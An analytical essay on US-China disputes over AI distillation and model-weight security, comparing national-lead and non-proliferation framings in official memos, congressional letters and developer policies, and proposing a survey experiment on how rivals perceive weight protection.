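*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes China's foreign ministry as hoping the United States would "refrain from making false accusations".

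China's commerce ministry gave the fullest answer on 9 September, and National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* translates it in full. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It said it was still willing to hold talks on AI, but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

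The charge of a double standard has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. But distilling DeepSeek's R1 is different from what the Chinese companies allegedly did. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to copy American companies' closed models, whose terms forbid it.

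The ministry objected in particular to security agencies issuing the advisory, because it thought this tied individual companies' interests to national security. The agencies had given it grounds for that view by calling the copying a threat to American technological leadership. A developer that ran its own identity checks and kept the records away from intelligence agencies would avoid this objection. But the ministry also called American companies' regional restrictions unfair, and those would remain even if no agency were involved.

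## National lead or non-proliferation in official and company statements

China's commerce ministry objected to the distillation advisory partly because it treated companies' interests as a matter of national security. American officials invite that objection when they use the lead-preservation framing, which holds that weights should be protected to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China. They also use a non-proliferation framing, which doesn't invite the objection because the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading to anyone.

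An isolated network works equally well for protecting a national lead and for preventing proliferation, so a foreign government can't tell from the equipment which purpose is intended. The texts that explain the programme provide some evidence, since they indicate whom the writers fear, what harm they expect from a theft and what they want to do about it.

### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, used both arguments when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he warned that a hostile non-state group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click. China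 has an interest in preventing the first harm, which would fall on it too, but would gain from the second. For both risks, Khanna asked for information on all known attempts by China or anyone else to reach the weights illegally, and on the companies' defences against them.

In his letters to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, by contrast, he said that neither country would win if humans lost control of AI, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. He asked about emergency shutdown, testing before release, their plans for AI that improves itself and their timelines for superintelligence. He also asked whether they would admit independent inspectors and help develop ways to verify a treaty. They had not answered his earlier request to join American developers in slowing down, and he told them that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty.

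None of the five subjects that IANS lists concerns how the Chinese companies guard their own weights. Yet if a non-state group could endanger humanity with a stolen model, an unreleased model from Alibaba might be as dangerous as one from OpenAI. Khanna applied the non-proliferation argument to theft from American companies, and looked to inspections and a slowdown to address the danger from Chinese companies.

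A third letter went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Among other things, Khanna asked for an assessment of how well Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic risks from AI. American agencies usually study what a rival can do, but this assessment would help Washington judge how much of the non-proliferation argument Beijing already accepts.

### The Kratsios memo and the senators' questions

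The lead-preservation argument was much more prominent in April. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. In it he accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of copying American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the harm as cheaper foreign products that match American ones on selected benchmarks. Kratsios promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable.

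The memo also contains the start of a non-proliferation argument. Kratsios warned that copiers can strip out a model's safeguards, which would matter to any country that terrorists might attack. But The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he also worried about losing mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". Neither concern led to its own remedy, since all four promises deal with copying and none with the safety of models that already exist abroad.

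A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to punish those who copy AI models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would have to publish a list of attackers, and could then restrict exports to them or freeze their assets. The article favours sanctions but points out that they would be discretionary, so the president could hold back if Chinese developers stopped and made verifiable commitments. Even a measure designed to protect a lead can therefore leave room for a bargain. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes an expert who thought Trump might not want to upset Xi before visiting Beijing in May.

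Kratsios wrote about copying a model through its answers. Later that month, Senator Jim Banks and others asked nine developers about their weights, including how the companies detect Chinese espionage, whether they could prevent a theft and whether they would report a threat to the government (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) also quotes a question about how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many have direct or indirect access to weights.

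RAND's limit on how many people may copy the weights applies regardless of nationality. The senators' count is based on nationality, so it would miss a spy with a Canadian passport. It would also pressure companies to move Chinese engineers away from sensitive work, and Beijing would hear about this from the engineers.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The fullest official statement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives the earlier document's full title, which begins with advancing American "leadership" and ends with fostering AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Biden, too, wanted to protect developers from foreign spies partly to keep an American lead.

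Trump's memorandum goes further in its aims, promising "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Patell and Guest examined how the United States could reassure rivals who fear it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a very similar idea. The table lists the provisions that matter most to a foreign reader. Its right-hand column is an inference about how a cautious government might read them.

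| Subject | What the memorandum requires | What a rival might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | Agencies must make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" | New commercial abilities will soon be military ones |
| **Control** | No company may be able to switch off or substantially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval | A developer cannot stop a use it objects to |
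| **Computing** | Officials must plan high-security computing sites and an AI test range within 90 days | A heavily guarded data centre may be a military one |
| **Protection** | The NSA and other agencies must form security partnerships with willing companies within 120 days | Intelligence services will learn how developers work |
| **Collection** | The director of national intelligence must give priority to foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness | The same services will be looking into the rival's own developers |

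The memorandum's protection clause is one paragraph long and puts the NSA's AI Security Center in charge of organising the partnerships. These may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, helping to vet staff and securing data centres. They may also cover research that companies cannot do alone and technical support like that given to arms manufacturers. This comes close to the government help that RAND thought SL5 would require. Most of these measures would be hard to object to if they appeared in a separate document.

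However, the partnerships are part of a plan for faster military and intelligence use. The secretary of war and the director of national intelligence must both speed up adoption and build the partnerships with developers. A rival that reads the whole memorandum learns that the American armed forces intend to make quick use of the models being protected, while American spies study the rival's models. In Jervis's terms, the memorandum makes a defensive measure harder to distinguish from an offensive posture.

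A developer would have limited scope to receive the protection without doing military work. The partnerships are for "willing" companies, and the clause does not require them to supply models in return. Elsewhere, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to share threat intelligence, so a company could lose its military contracts and still receive warnings about hackers.

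### The administration's reasons and its critics

The memorandum argues that earlier rules slowed agencies and made them depend on single suppliers, while competitors used military AI with little human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds that people who defend the country deserve the best AI available. Under the heading "Driving American AI Dominance", it lists the administration's other steps on AI, including May 2026 agreements to deploy eight companies' technology on classified military networks.

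An army also has practical reasons to protect a model it adopts. A thief who copies the weights can search them for weaknesses, and an intruder who alters them can sabotage an operation, so relying on an unguarded model would be reckless. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in his half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He argues that the government depends on AI it did not build and has to find ways to trust it. His safeguards make a model reliable and controllable for its American users, which does not in itself reassure anyone abroad.

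In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco also welcomed the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The privacy group EPIC, however, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum has nothing comparable to the framework that came with Biden's, which banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

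Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change (Nguyen and Horowitz). He mainly doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to keep to its own language about accountability. He is writing about Congress and the American public, but the doubt applies at least as strongly to foreign governments, which can't enforce that language through courts or elections.

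Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The refusal gave rivals some evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a company indifferent to military use would have kept the business. But rivals could also see that one developer's restraint had not deprived the American state of advanced models.

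### What the developers say

Developers' published safety policies lean towards non-proliferation. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened security for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard was meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and explicitly did not cover attacks by the most determined state programmes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also ties stronger security to dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

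Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links security levels to model abilities, and says these measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This is the full non-proliferation argument, and it would cover Chinese developers, though the framework does not propose helping them.

The same companies argue differently when they address Washington. In a July 2024 article, Sam Altman called for strong security so that an American-led coalition could keep its lead. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models by "new, obfuscated methods". Amodei has likewise argued for both pacing and keeping China behind. A company may sincerely hold both views, but Beijing can read both sets of documents and has no obvious reason to believe the milder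 one.

| Text | Feared thief | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kratsios memo** | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Cheap copies and lost safeguards | Shared information, joint defences, possible penalties |
| **Senators' letters** | The Chinese state and its agents | Loss of technology vital to American security and economic leadership | Vetting, insider controls, reports to the government |
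| **NSPM-11** | Adversaries in general, including those who distil models | Loss of a military and intelligence advantage | Security partnerships alongside faster adoption |
| **Khanna to American companies** | China and hostile non-state groups | A lost lead, or a danger to humanity | Disclosure of attempts and defences |
| **Khanna to Chinese companies** | None, since the subject is loss of control | A worldwide economic, biological or nuclear crisis | Slowdown, inspections, a treaty |
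| **Developers' safety policies** | Mostly non-state attackers | Weapons and cyberattacks | Stronger security as models become more dangerous |

### Where the two arguments lead to different policies

The two aims differ most sharply over a rival's weights. If the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, poorly secured weights in Hangzhou threaten Americans too, and helping to secure them makes sense. A country that wants a lead can instead use a rival's weak security to learn how far the rival has got. None of the texts in the table proposes protecting Chinese weights. The closest official remark is still Bessent's in May, about keeping models away from non-state groups.

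The policies overlap more in their treatment of allies. Preserving a lead is a reason to share with countries that strengthen the leader's side, while non-proliferation is a reason to avoid extra copies anywhere, even in friendly countries, but a weaker reason to avoid supervised use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers trusted organisations early access to Mythos, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A foreign water company that uses the model through Anthropic's own service can look for flaws in its systems without holding the weights. NSPM-11 promises allies the findings of American intelligence on foreign AI.

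Congressional investigators want to protect American models from copying, but they also want American companies to publish more weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese models that anyone can download. Its foreword compares them to the cheap network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after warnings from Congress. The report treats the release of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and its first recommendation is to "build the American alternative". Earlier, the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* had argued that American companies should not have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and Chinese open ones.

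This position is consistent if the published models are well behind the protected ones. But it depends largely on where a model comes from, whereas a non-proliferation policy would depend on what the model can do. Published weights that could help someone make a pathogen are equally dangerous whether they come from California or Beijing, and a harmless Chinese model raises no proliferation problem, however popular it is. The House Homeland Security Committee does raise one objection unrelated to the national lead, which is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests fail to detect.

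Finally, the two arguments differ on whether development should wait for better security. If nobody can yet prevent the theft of a model that can design weapons, the non-proliferation argument implies that developers should not build it until they can. Anthropic's safety policy once contained a commitment of this kind, but the company later dropped it. The national-lead argument implies that developers should improve security while they continue development, because waiting would give up the lead that security is meant to protect.

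### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Some people who want to keep the lead argue that it serves safety. A developer with a rival close behind has to release each model quickly, while one well ahead has time for testing and repairs, which it loses if its weights are stolen. Amodei's pacing proposal depends on the same reasoning.

Model theft may matter more as AI starts to speed up its own development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers are securing the gains they have copied just as AI nears this point, and notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models assisted in its own training. If a copied model can help build its successor, the leader loses more from a theft than the months it took to build the original.

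How much caution a lead can pay for depends on how much of it the leader is willing to give up. If L is the lead and M the margin the government insists on keeping, the time available for safety is

D = L − M.

In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said China's frontier models were about seven months behind America's. If Washington insisted on staying five months ahead, developers could delay by two months. A theft that cut the lead to one month would rule out any delay, so better security could preserve time for testing.

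But the calculation works only if M stays fixed. A government that wants a "decisive and enduring" advantage has set no upper limit on M, and may respond to a longer lead by demanding a larger margin. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt new models without delay rather than use any of the lead to wait. The leading American developer may also be only weeks ahead of another American company, in which case a national lead gives it no extra time unless both agree to wait.

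The argument is therefore strongest for a country that has verifiably committed to using its lead to proceed cautiously. Without such a commitment, a rival has to plan for the possibility that the leader will use the time to get further ahead. Katzke and Futerman's warning about preventive attack then applies, even if the leader is sincerely concerned about safety.

### Whether the wording matters

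A sceptic would reply that governments judge their rivals by their capabilities and ignore their statements. Changing the first page of NSPM-11 would leave the same AI models, chips and agencies in place. It would also require almost no sacrifice, so in the formal models both restrained and aggressive governments would do it. The Chinese companies did not answer Khanna's appeal to slow down for everyone's safety, which is compatible with this view but weak evidence for it, because they had little to gain from replying to an American opposition politician.

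The best answer to the sceptic is that a government's reasons affect which institutions and policies it chooses, and rivals can observe those. A government that mainly fears Chinese espionage will probably turn to counterintelligence, count Chinese employees and sanction Chinese companies. In July 2026 former officials urged Congress to have the intelligence agencies devote more resources to protecting AI developers, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A government that mainly fears terrorists has more reason to publish security standards and offer them to everyone, as McNaughton did with the idea of coded locks. In April an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai considered this kind of evidence, observing that a technical dispute about distillation had become a focus of coordinated action by the American government and industry.

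It is harder to show that the wording caused the policies. An administration that already wanted faster military adoption would naturally write about "overmatch", so the language may be a result of that aim. The Trump administration has also argued for both a national lead and non-proliferation. Bessent spoke in May of keeping models from non-state groups, and NSPM-11 followed within a month. The memorandum named officials and set deadlines of 90 and 120 days. By November, Bessent's remark had led to talks about testing and incidents, but no public agreement on protecting weights. A foreign government would have good reason to take the memorandum more seriously than the remark.

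This suggests that a developer's choice of partner matters more than the reasons given for the partnership. A rival should worry less about help from a civilian agency under published limits than about help from the NSA, even if the civilian agency talked about staying ahead and the NSA talked about terrorists.

Wording can still limit officials' later choices. Congress paid for fences around Russian bomb material because it accepted that a theft there would endanger Americans. If Congress funded a programme to protect model weights in order to beat China, it would be much harder to extend that programme to a Chinese developer.

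## Surveys, experiments and Chinese texts on how protection is read

A developer can keep its protection apart from racing and intelligence work, but it can't control how people in a rival country interpret that protection. Political scientists have studied similar judgements with survey experiments, in which participants read different, randomly assigned texts and then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the texts if it is larger than chance would produce. None of the experiments below covered protected model weights, so any conclusion about AI developers is an inference.

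### Fear and empathy in China and the United States

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching experiments on the Chinese and American publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They found evidence of the thinking behind Jervis's spiral model, especially among Chinese respondents. Chinese observers may therefore fail to recognise an American developer's precautions as precautions.

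They also tested an obvious remedy by asking participants to consider the other country's point of view. This shifted participants' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. One plausible reason is that an American who imagines how Beijing sees a new weapon may conclude either that Beijing is frightened and needs reassurance or that it is hostile and needs deterring.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) reviews behavioural research on both countries and warns of risks in perspective-taking. The foreword urges American officials to avoid "mirror imaging", or assuming that the other side thinks as they do. A developer would make this mistake if it designed a security programme around what would reassure Americans.

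The results of *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) bear most directly on non-offensive defence. Bell and Quek surveyed the Chinese and American publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. Some respondents first read a prompt about one of four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive forces, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the four easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

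This finding counts against any plan that relies on explaining that a measure is defensive. It is weaker evidence against Jervis, because a prompt about distinguishing offence from defence doesn't enable respondents to tell them apart. A Chinese inspector who had measured the data links of an American data centre would know much more than a respondent who had read a few sentences.

### Which signals people believe

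In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested whether people respond to costly signals as the formal models predict. The paper's supplement describes the participants as a national sample of American adults who took part online. They judged how credible a country was after it sent a signal that cost it nothing, a little or a lot.

For sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, raised credibility even when they were low. A developer that makes a small sacrifice may therefore be no more credible than one that issues a press release, unless the sacrifice works like a deposit.

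Expensive sunk costs persuaded Quek's participants, but Patell and Guest proved that in their model such costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. The results are compatible because they concern different promises. Quek writes mainly about resolve. A state that doesn't intend to defend an ally probably won't pay for a base on the ally's territory, but one that secretly wants dominance will pay to look peaceful. If people treat expense as a sign of sincerity in both cases, an aggressive developer could buy trust it doesn't deserve.

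Senders and receivers may also value a sacrifice differently. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs, which found gaps between senders' and receivers' behaviour. A company that has spent heavily on outside evaluators can't assume that observers in Beijing will give that spending as much weight as the company does.

Reassuring acts also carry less weight than alarming ones. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that they took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted conciliatory ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alarming act lowers trust by 10 points and a reassuring one raises it by 2. A developer would then need five reassuring acts to make up for one secret contract with an intelligence agency, so avoiding the contract would be much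 easier.

Reactions to hacking have been milder than these findings might suggest. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for other attacks of comparable size. That fits the war games Jon Lindsay cited, in which officials were reluctant to launch cyberattacks. But a cyberattack does damage that people can see and repair. Protecting model weights does no damage but may help their owner keep a lasting lead, which people might fear even if they would react mildly to a cyberattack.

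### From the public to governments

Studies of the public offer some evidence of how China would respond to an American security programme, even though ordinary citizens don't decide the response. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. However, this result is an average over many subjects, few of them as secret or technical as AI security.

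*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, tested members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how leaders and the public judged another country's resolve. How credible leaders found a signal varied widely with their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. The same measure could therefore persuade one official but not an equally well-informed colleague.

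Governments also make such judgements in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. Three earlier experiments found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases including reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. An offer to let inspectors check data links could therefore lose much of its appeal in Beijing just because it came from the United States.

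Officials will probably read a new security measure less generously in a crisis, when they have less time to think, which is another reason to introduce it early. Across four studies, one of which hurried its participants, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuition favours retaliation and shows of firmness, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy.

### How Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo

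The best evidence from inside a rival's armed forces concerns a display of ability rather than a security measure. In 2016 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, demonstrated AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. Xiao studied the reaction to AlphaGo in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications for a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*.

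Military interest in AI might have grown that year anyway, so Xiao used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo. The method combines several comparison series, such as the number of papers on other subjects, into a weighted average that closely matches the series of interest before the event. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards:

effect = Y(AI) − Σ wⱼYⱼ,

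where Y(AI) is the number of AI papers, Yⱼ is the number in comparison series j, and wⱼ is that series' weight. If AI papers rose from 200 to 320 a year while the weighted average rose from 200 to 240, the estimate would be 80 extra papers a year. These figures are illustrative. Xiao's own estimate was a significant increase, which the dissertation calls a "Sputnik moment" for China.

The method can mislead if something else affected only AI research at about the same time. Around 2014, the United States had begun its Third Offset strategy, a plan to widen its technological lead over Russia and China, and Chinese officers may have been responding partly to that. Lawfare also describes Chinese military thinkers who expected AI to bring a battlefield "singularity", where combat moves too fast for humans to follow. People who already held that view would have paid attention to any impressive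 AI system.

Xiao therefore also read what the Chinese military researchers had written. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao reports that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". The researchers counted DeepMind, a company based in London, as part of American power, even though its founders had reportedly obtained a promise from Google in 2014 that their technology would not serve military purposes.

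This is a problem for decoupling, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A military planner can sensibly treat a company's best model as a sign of what its country could build, even if the company never works with the army. That is a judgement about capability, and the planner might still distinguish between companies when judging intentions. Xiao's evidence is more about capability than intentions.

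*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, has evidence on the second, though from the opposite direction. It traces how American officials judged Chinese technology companies from the 1990s onwards. At first, officials approved exports to civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As the Chinese state, private companies and armed forces became more closely connected, officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. They moved towards restrictions on China as a whole, including the chip controls of October 2022.

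Kot argues that a rival looks beyond the technology to how far a state can direct its companies and how closely civilian and military industry depend on each other. If Beijing reasons the same way, it will care more about the NSA's partnerships with developers than about how well the weights are protected. Kot warns that the thesis rests on a single case. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because officials who already feared China for other reasons would have been readier both to see military links and to restrict exports.

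### Public messages and private beliefs

A text written for foreign governments is weak evidence of what its writers believe. China's commerce ministry had an interest in calling the distillation accusations baseless whether or not they were true. Its objections to the security agencies' involvement may have been sincere, but they were also useful in a trade dispute. The objections concerned accusations of copying and Chinese customers' access to American services, not how a developer stores its weights.

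Texts for domestic readers are somewhat better evidence, so Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their comparison of Chinese and American documents and concentrated on what each country tells its own people. But governments know that foreigners read those documents too.

The same problem affects an early 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, on how artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most mental work) would change war. According to the translator's notes in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the newspaper's readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police, although it also circulates publicly. The article shows what officers may discuss and perhaps what their superiors want them to think about, but it doesn't establish what the leadership has concluded.

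Scholars have more freedom but less influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di reads the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan alongside a consensus that he says American strategists had reached by 2015 about the key arenas of the future. He lists the plan's priorities as innovation, infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan's title, *Winning the Race*, gives Chinese readers a reason to connect American AI security with competition.

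The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Researchers at military and security-linked institutions had used the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for China's defence, so they evidently thought the models worth copying. This gives the Chinese military a practical reason to dislike stronger protection, besides any fear of American dominance, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

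A government's silence about a rival's fortified data centres is also ambiguous. The government might see no threat in them, or it might prefer not to reveal its interest in what they contain.

### An experiment on weight protection

An experiment could test decoupling by varying three features of an AI developer independently. Chinese participants would read a short description of an American company with the world's most capable model, and American participants would read about a Chinese one. Each description would combine one option from each row of the table below.

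| Feature | Version 0 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security (S)** | Ordinary commercial protection | An isolated network, armed guards and strict limits on outgoing data |
| **Intelligence ties (I)** | Warnings from a civilian agency only | Intelligence officers help to run the security programme |
| **Pace (P)** | The company has agreed to delay its next model | The company is training its next model as fast as it can |

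This makes eight descriptions. Participants would rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the company is helping its country seek dominance. They would then say whether their own government should respond with talks, more spending on AI, espionage or sabotage. The second question matters because people can feel threatened without wanting to escalate.

If decoupling works, strong security should cause little alarm by itself but much more when combined with intelligence ties or a fast pace. The invented ratings below fit that pattern.

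| Ties and pace | Ordinary security | Strong security | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian warnings, delayed model** | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| **Intelligence officers, delayed model** | 48 | 55 | 7 |
| **Civilian warnings, fast pace** | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| **Intelligence officers, fast pace** | 60 | 72 | 12 |

If strong security instead raised the rating by 7 points in every row, it would alarm people whatever else the company did. Decoupling wouldn't change that effect, but it could still be worthwhile, since a company without intelligence ties or a fast pace would start from a lower rating.

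The experiment would have to be large. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. They would need about 2,200 participants in each country to detect an average effect of 3 points from one feature. They would need four times as many, or about 8,700, to detect a 3-point difference between two such effects, which is what decoupling predicts. Even then, the estimate for the top row would have a margin of error of about ±2 points.

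The researchers would also have to keep the descriptions short. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that more contextual detail weakens the effect of whatever the experimenter changes. The paper also found that who the actors are can change the results in some situations, so it would be sensible to give some participants a real company's name and others an invented one.

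If the experiment simply told participants that the company has no intelligence ties, it would make reassurance look too easy, because a real government has to find this out for itself. Half of the participants could instead learn about the ties from the company's own statement, and the other half from inspectors sent by their own government. The difference between the two groups would measure how much more verification reassures people than a company's statement does, but using both sources would double the number of descriptions to 16.

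The researchers would start with public samples because they are affordable. They could then repeat a smaller version with retired officials and security specialists, working alone and in committees. Chinese participants might hesitate to contradict their government's position, even in an anonymous survey. Comparing ratings across the different descriptions would remove part of that problem, since exaggerating suspicion of every American company by the same amount doesn't change the differences between the ratings. The comparison wouldn't help if participants gave every company the highest possible suspicion rating.
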